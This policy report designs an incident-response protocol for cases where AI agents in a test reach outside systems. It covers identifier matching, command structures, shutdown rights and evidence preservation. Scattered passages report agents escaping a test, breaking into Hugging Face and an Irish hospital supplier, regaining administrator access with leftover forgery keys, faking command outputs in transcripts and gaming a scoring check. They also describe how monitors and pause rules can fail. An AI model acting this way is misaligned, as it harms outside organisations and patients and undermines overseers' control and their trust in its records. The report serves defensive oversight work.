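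The first notice is best sent through a central coordinator, because the sender doesn't yet know who else is involved. Once the coordinator has connected the developer with the supplier, they should move to a shared call, because relaying every question through the coordinator would slow them down. Any party should be free to bypass a coordinator that hasn't answered within 15 minutes.

### How two investigators find the match

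Stolen credentials found in OpenAI's cleanup led OpenAI and Hugging Face to discover on 20 July that they were investigating the same event. A protocol can make such discoveries routine by having both sides send identifiers (exact pieces of text that might appear in both sets of records) to the coordinator.

| Identifier | What a match shows | Risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access token | Almost certainly the same event, if the token was not public | Whoever reads it can use it until the issuer cancels it |
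| Account that agents created on an outside service | Probably the same agents | Small, since no customer owns it |
| Name of an internal server | Probably the same source, if the name is unusual | Helps an attacker map the network |
| Customer's account name | Possibly the same event | Identifies the customer |
| Internet address | Little by itself, since many customers of a cloud provider may share one | Can point to an innocent customer |

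A match on a private token justifies an immediate call. For weaker identifiers, the coordinator could require two matches within a few hours of each other, which is one reason for everyone to record times in UTC.

Companies can compare many identifiers without revealing them. A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and no practical method can turn a fingerprint back into the text. The supplier and the developer each send the coordinator the fingerprint of the stolen credential, and the coordinator sees that they match without learning the credential.

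Sharing a fingerprint in place of the original value protects a long random token, because one with 30 random letters and digits has about 6 × 10⁵³ possible values, far too many for anyone to try. But the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can fingerprint them all and find the match. Customer names are easy to guess too. Members can mix a shared secret key into each calculation, which stops outsiders from testing guesses but doesn't stop other members.

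Private set intersection closes that gap. The developer converts each entry *x* on its list into a number *h*(*x*) and raises it to a secret power *a*, and the supplier does the same to its own list with a secret power *b*. They swap the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Every entry now has the form *h*(*x*)^(*ab*), so two results match only if the original entries were the same. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly recover the secret powers. Both companies learn which entries they share and how long the other's list is, but nothing about the remaining customers. The method needs software that both have installed and tested, so keyed fingerprints and a trusted coordinator are probably enough for most incidents.

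All these methods require the parties to format their data identically. A capital letter or a stray space changes the whole fingerprint, so the protocol has to specify details such as whether to write a server's name in full. Fingerprints of customers' names may still count as personal data under EU law, which is a good reason to send only those connected with the suspicious activity.

Developers can often deal with stolen tokens more quickly, because many begin with letters that identify the company that issued them. A developer that finds one in its agents' files can contact the issuer directly, and the issuer can cancel it before anyone shares it further. GitHub, which hosts software code, already alerts many issuers automatically when their tokens appear in public code.

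The harder problem is that OpenAI did not suspect its own agents on 17 July, so it had no reason to send anything for comparison. Developers could address this by registering fingerprints of a test's server names and outgoing addresses before the test begins. Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's internal server. If OpenAI had registered that name, Hugging Face could have found the source by itself as soon as its staff noticed the name. However, registration would show the coordinator how many tests each developer runs, and it would miss accounts that agents create during a test. The idea is untested, but it is the only measure here that would work before the developer knows anything is wrong.

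### The Traffic Light Protocol

The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, is a set of marks that tell a recipient how far a message may travel.

| Mark | Who may see the message | Possible use in the Irish case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A flaw that the agents are still exploiting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Details of how the evaluator built the test |
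| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | The supplier's warning to its hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Fingerprints for other hospital suppliers to search for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public statement |

NIST, NSA and CISA marked their October practices TLP:CLEAR. FIRST's 2020 guidelines carry the mark's older name, TLP:WHITE.

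The choice between the two amber marks affects how soon the supplier can warn the hospitals. If the developer marked its notice to the supplier AMBER+STRICT, the supplier would need the developer's permission first, and on a Saturday night there might be nobody at the developer with the authority to give it.

The marks are requests and have no legal force. A recipient can ignore them, and a court or parliament can override them, so public authorities should tell the other parties beforehand which of their records may become public. FIRST suggests that sharing communities could expel members that leak. That would deter a developer that values its membership, but not the hospital supplier, which joins for a single incident.

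### Existing guidelines and sharing centres

FIRST's guidelines are the closest thing to a tested procedure for handling a problem shared by many companies. They grew out of work with a US government agency on flaws that affect several companies' products at once. One such flaw, httpoxy, was first found in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated its effect across similar products until 2016, when a working attack appeared. It then received 14 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Investigators of AI incidents could likewise fail to connect related cases, so the coordinator should give matching reports a single case number.

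The guidelines also offer a compromise between silence and full disclosure, which is to tell others when to be ready before giving them the details. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project, whose encryption software runs on much of the internet, announced that it would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May. This gave companies five days to prepare while revealing almost nothing to attackers. A coordinator could similarly ask hospital suppliers to have staff ready on Saturday evening without yet explaining how the agents got in.

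The FIRST guidelines fit AI badly in one respect. They treat a flaw in a product that is experimental, internal or still in development as affecting no users, and therefore as needing no coordination, with a few exceptions. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which does not affect outsiders while it is in a laboratory, but AI agents can reach outside systems during an internal test, as the agents that reached Hugging Face did. A drafter who copied the guidelines would need to remove this exemption first.

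US government schemes are less settled. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign agencies. The playbook offers voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, but it predates both the 2026 incidents and the term "control incident", and its current status is unclear. CISA is still active in this field and helped write the October practices. However, Geller (2026) reports that the agency has no place in the White House's AI task force, and that experts fear the task force will struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure as a result. Drafters can borrow the playbook's procedures, but they should ask CISA who would handle their reports before including the agency in a protocol.

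There is even less reason to include the planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, in a protocol. Companies in a sector use an ISAC to exchange warnings about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned three federal offices to create one for AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described the work as a continuing policy dialogue and knew of no completion date, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and has an interest in which option is chosen, but hospitals and their suppliers may well pay more attention to a health-sector centre they already know than to a new body for AI.

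EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced an AI-ISAC set up by an association of information-sharing organisations. It is separate from the planned federal centre of the same name, so if a protocol's only instruction is to "notify the AI-ISAC", an urgent message could go to the wrong centre.

Two other American efforts concern a related problem, software flaws that AI finds. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about such flaws and coordinate their responses. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government has oversold its Gold Eagle programme, although it could help organisations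 decide what to repair first. Neither effort would obviously help a company that finds an unidentified agent in its network.

ExecutiveGov reports that NIST may revise SP 800-150, its guide to sharing cyber threat information, and the revision could eventually supply a common format.

### Routing reports from finders to defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes that anyone who discovers a dangerous ability in a model report it to a coordinator, which would pass the report to defenders. For example, a tester who found that a model could hack into power stations would tell a government coordinator, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare for the threat.

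*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts this design to models that developers use internally, and extends it to loss of control and security breaches. The coordinator would sort reports by how much damage the model could do, whether a compromise is confirmed or only possible, and whether there are signs that several developers have the same problem. It would then send each report to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree its first steps in advance. The groups would be independent of the developers whose reports they receive, and staff on loan from a developer would not work on that developer's cases.

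Assigning responsibility in advance is the best part of the proposal. Many reporting schemes end once an official receives the report, whereas here a named group would have to act on it. The standard report is also meant to help defenders without disclosing trade secrets, which might make developers more willing to send one.

The design has gaps when agents are already inside an organisation's network. The Irish case involves both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so two groups might wait for each other unless the coordinator names one to lead. The defenders are mostly experts and officials, and the paper gives the hospital supplier no clear way to report what it sees. The search for connections also compares developers with each other, but the missing connection in July was between a developer and its victim. A coordinator could fill these gaps by accepting reports from affected organisations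 and comparing identifiers. The paper proposes testing the system in exercises, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly it would work.

### Early notice against premature or leaked notice

The main objection to early notices is that they will often be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set as though a company has already found the cause. A wrong notice can also do direct harm. If the developer named the wrong Irish company, that company might disconnect systems that hospitals were using, and its customers might hear of a breach that never happened.

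Leaks are the second worry. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* advises shorter embargoes (periods of agreed silence) in larger cases, because the chance of a leak grows sharply with each added party. Suppose each party has an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking during an incident. With seven parties, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97⁷, or 19 per cent, and with 30 parties it is 60 per cent. If the message describes an unrepaired flaw, criminals can use the leaked information to find it.

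Companies also fear the legal consequences. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that a former US government forum gave participants liability protection for discussing incidents, and that its replacement doesn't. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, thinks that protection was one reason executives spoke candidly. His members would benefit from its return, and the fear may be exaggerated, but it is real. Officials seem to accept the point, since the White House task force has discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

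Early notice matters because the sender usually can't judge how useful its facts are to others. An account name that means nothing to the developer may be the one the supplier is looking for. Delay also leaves stolen credentials working and flaws unfixed, as happened with the Medicare portal. The large majority of the documented failures in 2026 were late notices. CNA reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, and TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm its May breach.

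The case for early notice is stronger, because most objections concern what a notice contains and who receives it. The Forum's point about finding the cause is a fair criticism of requiring a full report within a day, but a first notice can list the cause as unknown. The developer can send it to one coordinator instead of 30 companies and leave out the names of possible victims. If a notice describes an unrepaired flaw, that part should go only to the organisation that can fix it.

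Some harm from false alarms will remain, but the protocol can limit it by requiring the sender to promptly cancel a mistaken notice in a message to everyone who received the original, and by ruling out penalties for honest mistakes. The protocol should also assume that a leak will eventually happen. After a leak, FIRST advises reviewing the repair timetable at once and giving users interim guidance on protecting themselves. In the Irish case, that would mean warning the hospitals on Saturday afternoon with incomplete facts, before they read about the incident in the news.

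## Deciding who leads and who can order a shutdown

By Saturday afternoon in the Irish case, the developer and the supplier may have found each other, but someone still has to stop the test. A protocol needs to state who leads the whole response and, separately, who may order each step. An engineer can have authority to stop a test without leading the response, which matters when the leader has no access to the machines and so can't stop it.

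### Developer, agency or shared leadership

The developer is the obvious candidate to lead because it knows the model and can act within minutes. But it also wants to finish its test and protect its reputation, and the hospital supplier could reasonably refuse to take orders from the company whose agents had broken in.

A government agency can put public safety ahead of the test, and it may have legal powers that companies lack. But in the Irish case, no agency has authority over everyone.

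Under unified command, the organisations lead together and each keeps its own authority. The United States uses this arrangement for oil spills. The company responsible for the spill joins the command group, and a federal coordinator, often from the Coast Guard, has the final say. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, BP had the engineers and undersea robots needed to close the well, while officials knew little about wells at that depth. Officials first estimated the leak at 1,000 barrels a day and then at 5,000, but government scientists later concluded that it had exceeded 50,000. The officials had the authority to direct BP, but they couldn't judge its plans properly until they brought in their own scientists.

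### How the Incident Command System works

Unified command is part of the Incident Command System, which firefighters in California developed in the 1970s. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* describes how the system spread from forest fires to other emergencies, until the US Department of Homeland Security required it at every level of government.

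An incident commander sets the objectives and has up to four sections to carry them out. Operations does the work, planning gathers information and prepares the next plan, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance tracks the costs. Separate officers handle safety, public information and contact with other organisations. At a small fire the commander may do all of this alone and add sections only if the fire grows. Each person reports to one supervisor, who normally manages three to seven people.

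The commander divides a long response into fixed periods, often 12 hours each, and approves a plan for each one. In an AI incident, operations staff would stop the agents while planning staff combined the companies' records.

When several organisations have legal responsibility, a small group leads the response instead of a single commander. Each organisation sends someone authorised to make commitments on its behalf, and the group agrees on one set of objectives and one plan. It also chooses one operations chief, so that engineers don't receive conflicting orders.

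### Why the system works for firefighters

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied why a fire department's bureaucratic system could cope with fast-changing emergencies. They found that firefighters could change the system's structure as they worked, that the department allowed limited improvisation, and that crews took care to maintain a shared understanding of the emergency.

Commanders added roles as a fire grew, and people moved between roles. Authority over a problem could also shift to whoever understood it best, regardless of rank. In an AI incident, a security manager might lead while the engineer who built the test decides how to stop it. But Bigley and Roberts based this explanation on one department whose members trained together and handled emergencies routinely, so their study does not show that strangers could use the structure as well.

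*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) examines the incident command system when several organisations use it together. The organisations formed a hierarchy on paper but behaved like a network of independent bodies. They had trouble coordinating, and they shared authority and sometimes disputed it. Where formal orders were not enough, they depended on trust. An AI protocol could appoint a commander, but a cloud provider that distrusted the commander would still consult its own lawyers before following an order.

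Researchers disagree about how far to centralise command in an emergency. Groenendaal and co-authors contrast scholars who favour placing independent organisations under a temporary chain of command with others who prefer to leave decisions dispersed. The two sides disagree partly because they study different emergencies. Supporters of a temporary chain of command often draw on fire departments' ordinary work, while many critics have studied disasters such as Hurricane Katrina.

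### The conditions that AI companies and regulators lack

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), studied nine disasters involving federal search and rescue teams. They concluded that the Incident Command System was a partial solution. It worked best when its users belonged to a community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised ways of working appeared during the response. They predicted that using it as a comprehensive principle for managing disasters in the United States would probably fail.

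AI developers and regulators mostly lack that kind of community. A few developers know each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't train for emergencies with regulators, and the hospital supplier has no working relationship with any of them. The work isn't routine either, because companies have only recently begun responding to agents inside other organisations' systems. New participants also keep appearing, and in 2026 they included independent investigators and owners of small websites, whom no developer would have planned to include in an organisation chart.

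Requiring everyone to adopt the system would not create these conditions. *Examining the utility of ICS*, a study of California's state fire agency, reports that the agency often shares command with organisations that are unfamiliar with the system and seem uncomfortable using it. After Hurricane Katrina, David Neal and Gary Webb found that training during the response did not seem to help people who had never heard of the system. Explaining its four sections and chain of command to the Irish supplier on Saturday would probably waste an hour.

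An AI protocol should therefore borrow only a few parts of the system, such as one operations chief, a named deputy for each role and a short written plan every few hours. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has adapted the system for crises in which the response depends heavily on scientific knowledge. The agency's work resembles an AI investigation more closely than firefighting does, but adapting a command structure is easier for one agency than for seven independent organisations.

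Leadership can also depend on severity, using the illustrative levels proposed for notices. The developer could lead while agents remain inside its own systems or have only posted on public sites. Unified command would suit level 3, when agents have broken into another organisation. A public authority should lead at level 4, when lives or essential services are in danger, although it can command only the organisations under its jurisdiction and will need the others' agreement. If nobody yet knows whose agents they are, the affected organisation leads in its own systems.

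### Decision rights in the Irish case

The table below proposes who should make each decision in the Irish case. The times are starting points for an exercise and do not come from research. The model under test is unreleased, so the row on withdrawing a deployed model would apply only if the developer found the same behaviour in a model that customers already use.

| Step | Who decides | Whom they consult | Whom they tell | If the decider does not answer |
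|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agents | Evaluator's on-call engineer; the developer's engineer may also order it | Nobody beforehand | Cloud provider, supplier, coordinator | After 10 minutes, the developer withdraws access to the model |
| Revoke the stolen credentials | Supplier's on-call engineer | Hospitals, if their staff use the same accounts | Developer, coordinator | After 15 minutes, the cloud provider blocks traffic from the test to the supplier |
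| Isolate the cloud account | Cloud provider's duty manager | Evaluator, about other work on the account | Developer, supplier, coordinator | After 15 minutes, the provider's night operator cuts the test machines off from the internet and deletes nothing |
| Disconnect the supplier | Supplier's senior manager on call | Hospitals and Ireland's cyber authority | Developer, coordinator | Nobody disconnects the supplier from outside; hospitals may close their own links, and the authority keeps calling |
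| Withdraw a deployed model | A named executive at the developer | EU AI Office and customers that run essential services | Other customers, coordinator, the public | After one hour, the developer's duty engineer stops the model from acting on outside systems |
| Resume tests | Developer and evaluator together | Supplier, cloud provider, coordinator | Authorities that received notices | Tests stay stopped |

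Suppose the developer asked the evaluator at 11:30 to halt the agents and was still waiting for confirmation when it sent its first notice at 11:40. Under this table, the developer would now withdraw access to the model without another call. If the evaluator has its own copy of the model, withdrawing access may not stop the agents, and the developer should ask the cloud provider to isolate the machines immediately.

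Each default has to be something another party can do. Nobody outside the supplier can cancel the supplier's passwords, for example, so the cloud provider blocks traffic. The provider needs a clause in its contract with the evaluator that allows this without the customer's consent, or its night operator may hesitate for fear of a lawsuit. Blocking traffic leaves the stolen passwords usable from elsewhere, so the authority must keep trying to reach the supplier.

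If nobody replies, the test stops but the supplier stays connected, because halting a harmless test wastes some hours of computing, whereas disconnecting a hospital supplier can affect patients. When criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware in May 2021, the service switched off all its computer systems to contain the damage. Hospitals returned to paper records and cancelled many appointments, and recovery took months. Switching off may still have been right, but a cloud provider in another country could not have judged the effect on patients.

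One defensible rule would let any core party stop the test but require agreement to restart it. Suppose four parties each have a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency in time. If all four had to agree, they would stop the test in 13 per cent of emergencies (0.6⁴). If any one of them could stop it, that would rise to 97 per cent (1 − 0.4⁴). False alarms would also be more common. If each party had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a harmless test, at least one would do so about 8 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that the parties judge independently. In practice they would often be looking at the same alarm, so the advantage of letting any party stop the test would be smaller.

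A default also counters decision inertia, but it does not protect against a false answer. An AI agent that could send messages from an engineer's account might report that the test was under control. A decision to continue should therefore come by telephone or another channel outside the affected systems.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rules

OpenAI adopted something close to a default after the Hugging Face incident. Its monitors examine models' written reasoning and tool use. When a monitor detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.

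OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they no longer need to prove that something is wrong before stopping. If the notice took the full 30 minutes and the assessment took another 30, the pause would come an hour after the monitor found the problem.

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping tests five and a half hours after the security alert. Under the new rule, they would have started four and a half to five hours earlier, if the rule also applied to alerts from other security tools. The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster during those five and a half hours, though an earlier pause might still have come too late to prevent this.

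The wording could fail in a case like the June alarm. The alarm was correct, because agents were scanning the network, but responders let the test continue. Another team might make the same judgement and call the alarm a false positive because the activity seemed harmless. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen.

OpenAI's August report said the company was also building a system to end tests automatically if the people it paged did not respond quickly. Until that system works, the rule depends on someone answering the page. The company was also developing tools to halt tests across all its systems, and planned to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected organisations and approve a restart.

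These rules bind only OpenAI. An evaluator testing an OpenAI model on machines it rents could still wait until Monday, and the rules give an affected organisation no right to demand a pause. OpenAI could extend the rules to its evaluators by contract and treat a verified call from an affected organisation as a severe alert. Hugging Face could not have used such a right on 17 July, because it didn't yet know that the agents were OpenAI's.

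### Proposals for government-led emergency response

Proposals for a larger government role came before the 2026 incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argued that the US government should prepare for urgent national security threats from AI even without knowing their form or timing, as it does for terrorism and pandemics. Loss of control was one of the three scenarios the paper examined.

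*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The report found no clear threshold for when such an event should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety policies.

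The report recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition and criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting and improve the tracking of computing resources. Developers would write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare fast, flexible containment. This leaves much of the technical response with the companies. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A shutdown order would then have little effect unless someone still controlled the machines.

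Gruetzemacher (2026) addresses the harder case of a system that already operates outside anyone's control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. The Irish case is much milder because the developer can still withdraw the model and the cloud provider can isolate the machines. A protocol for ordinary break-ins should not depend on measures designed for a catastrophe, but it can specify when to hand over to the officials who would use them.

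In the United States, it is unclear which officials those would be. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the federal government to build the capacity to contain significant AI incidents, and argues that the White House's AI Action Plan leaves questions about authority open.

China has a more developed emergency structure. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. China's emergency law divides the work into four phases:

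1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

This gives Chinese authorities an established system for mobilising people and resources, but it doesn't show that they could stop a runaway test quickly. The existing AI rules mostly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues' proposal covers the first two phases. Regulators would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit beforehand to safety measures that apply when a model crosses a threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. These requirements might prevent the Irish incident,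 but they would not settle who halts the agents at 11:30.

Some exercises have focused on much more senior decision-makers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. Ministers may have to decide whether to withdraw a model that essential services use, or how to respond to another country, but an engineer should be able to stop a test without waiting for them to meet.

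### A regulator's power to order a shutdown

A regulator can be useful when a developer refuses to act, because a voluntary protocol cannot force it to stop.

Existing laws only partly meet the need for someone who can order a shutdown. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These powers are better suited to a model already on the market than to an unreleased one that an evaluator is testing. Under California's SB 53, the state receives incident reports but has no express power to order a model's shutdown.

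The main objection to letting regulators order a shutdown is that they know too little. They may not know which machines run the agents, whether stopping one process will start another, or which hospitals rely on the same model. An order to "shut down the model" could interrupt medical services while leaving the agents running on another copy of the model.

Deciding that something must stop can require less knowledge than deciding how to stop it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in five months, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, before investigators had established the cause. The US regulator said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing so, then grounded the aircraft on 13 March after receiving new evidence. China's early order was cautious and, with hindsight, right. Grounding an aircraft is a simpler case,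 though, because a parked plane is safe and airlines know where each one is. Shutting down an AI model may itself cause harm, and the regulator may not know everywhere the model is running.

The best arrangement is probably to give the regulator a narrow emergency power. It could order the developer to halt a named test, or to stop a deployed model from acting on outside systems, for up to 72 hours. The regulator would need credible evidence that agents had exceeded their limits, but not an explanation of why they had done so. The developer would choose the technical method and prove that it had worked. Any extension would require written reasons and advice from engineers who do not work for the developer.

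The developer should give the regulator a current list of the essential services that depend on a deployed model and a tested way to restrict the model without cutting those services off. If agents are already harming people, the regulator may have to order a wider shutdown before its advisers are certain. In the Irish case, nobody has reported harm to patients by Saturday noon, so a regulator should stop the test and let the supplier and the hospitals decide which of their own connections to close.

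## Preserving evidence, investigating and informing the public

An engineer who stops the test on Saturday may erase the best record of why the agents left it. Shutting down a machine clears its memory, and many test systems delete a machine as soon as its run ends. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on what evidence to keep and how to stop the agents without destroying it.

### What to keep and who holds it

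| Evidence | Usual holder | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts: instructions, reasoning and commands | Developer or evaluator | What each agent did and the reasons it gave | Machine resets, short retention, tampering by agents |
| Model weights, with the exact version and settings | Developer | Whether the model behaves the same way again | A newer version replaces them |
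| Test environment: tasks, scoring software, permissions | Evaluator | Whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour | Engineers repair or delete it |
| Memory and disks of the test machines | Cloud provider or evaluator | Programs still running and keys in use | Shutdown or rebuilding |
| Network and account logs | Cloud provider | Which outside systems the agents reached, and when | Automatic deletion |
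| Files and accounts on outside services | Those services | Stolen data and the agents' tools | Hasty clean-up |
| Access logs, altered files, stolen credentials | Affected organisation | What the agents did after they got in | Overwriting, or restoring from a backup |
| Notes of alarms, calls and decisions | Every party | What staff knew when they decided | Nobody writes them |

Scoring software is important evidence because it explains much of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce their test's answers, then spent days trying to fool a check on how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The exact prompt matters too. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left it out, so outsiders can't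 judge whether its wording played a part.

Automatic deletion can easily destroy evidence because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing. It stored only two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the accident. An AI protocol should let any party send a preservation notice that obliges the others to suspend deletion immediately. It should also require parties to keep ordinary test records for a minimum period. A year would be reasonable, since Anthropic found one incident seven months late and, in October, OpenAI was reviewing tests that were eleven months old.

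Agents can also damage the record. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined contained faked command results. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless command while a hidden program supplied the output. The two organisations found only small trials but could not rule out subtler cases. Logs should therefore go to storage where the test machines can add entries but not alter existing ones.

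### Stopping agents without losing the evidence

Responders can stop most outside harm quickly and still preserve evidence by disconnecting a machine from the network without switching it off. The developer can then withdraw the model, which prevents the agents from choosing new steps. Withdrawing the model isn't enough by itself, because scripts the agents left behind can keep running. In July, such scripts kept sending information to the agents' message board after the agents' own runs had ended.

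A protocol could set this order:

1. The cloud provider cuts the test machines' outside connections and leaves them switched on. The affected organisation cancels stolen credentials at the same time, and notes which ones and when.
2. The developer or evaluator stops all calls to the model.
3. The cloud provider freezes the machines and copies their memory, then their disks.
4. Each party copies its logs to separate storage, with a fingerprint of every file, so that anyone can detect later changes.
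5. The responders copy what the agents left on outside services, and then ask those services to remove it.
6. The engineers wipe and rebuild the machines.

If the first two steps fail and agents are still reaching other organisations, the engineers should switch the machines off and accept the loss. They should do this from the start when lives are in danger.

With tens of thousands of agents running, as in July, nobody could copy every machine's memory. The provider could first copy memory from the machines that contacted outside systems, then from a random sample of the rest. Transcripts are much smaller, so the developer should keep them all.

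OpenAI's responders copied the agents' files at Organization 1 before deleting them. If they had deleted the files without copying them, they might have missed the credentials that linked the two investigations.

However, leaving evidence where the agents can reach it is dangerous. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents from a different model found keys and code for forgery that earlier agents had left on its package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

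### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR and Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's invitation, reached an agreement with the company on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI and Hugging Face had found their connection. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and published on 26 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

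OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Forlini gives the narrower dates as the scope. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents, their instructions, reasoning and cooperation. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. Readers therefore got almost no independent information about how the company had managed the agents, though they learned a great deal about what the agents did.

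The investigators' access improved during the work. They began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by their second visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that much was missing, and OpenAI checked and found that the set covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 to agents in their collection.

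That test is worth copying because it let the outsiders measure what they lacked instead of relying on the company's word. OpenAI also deserves credit for the improvement, since it could have refused the second and third visits.

The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, or search the company's systems themselves. Resets had erased parts of many transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained the ability to alter it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had changed it significantly.

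There was so much text that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators caught those errors but expected there were others, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them. A later team could use a different developer's model, or run an open-weight one on isolated machines if trade secrets are a concern.

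OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the marked cuts.

METR writes in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The worry is reasonable for a group that needs developers' permission to work. That is a good argument for an arrangement in which outside investigators don't need permission.

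### How American accident investigators use manufacturers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways and water. It lacks the staff to understand every aircraft in detail, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and others "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers join working groups led by an NTSB investigator and help to collect and check the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party.

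The board's staff draft the report, and its members vote on the cause. The parties may submit proposed conclusions, which the board publishes, but they do not write the analysis. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for parties to cooperate.

A party that breaks the rules can be removed from an investigation. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published information about the crash without approval. Tesla claimed that it had already withdrawn. The board was still able to complete the investigation in 2020 because its legal power to obtain evidence did not depend on Tesla's participation. Investigators working at the invitation of an AI developer would probably have had to stop if the developer withdrew or was removed.

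A RAND study published in 2000 warned that parties to NTSB investigations have a reason to steer the fact-finding when they face large lawsuits, and it urged the board to use more independent experts. METR and Redwood needed four weeks, whereas the NTSB's final reports take a year or more. Other developers would want to hear about a dangerous behaviour much sooner than that, so an AI investigation should publish preliminary findings, as the NTSB does, usually after about a month.

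The table compares the two sets of terms and suggests what a protocol could fix in advance.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI's invitation | Required by law for aviation | The coordinator may start an investigation of any break-in, using a list of investigators agreed beforehand |
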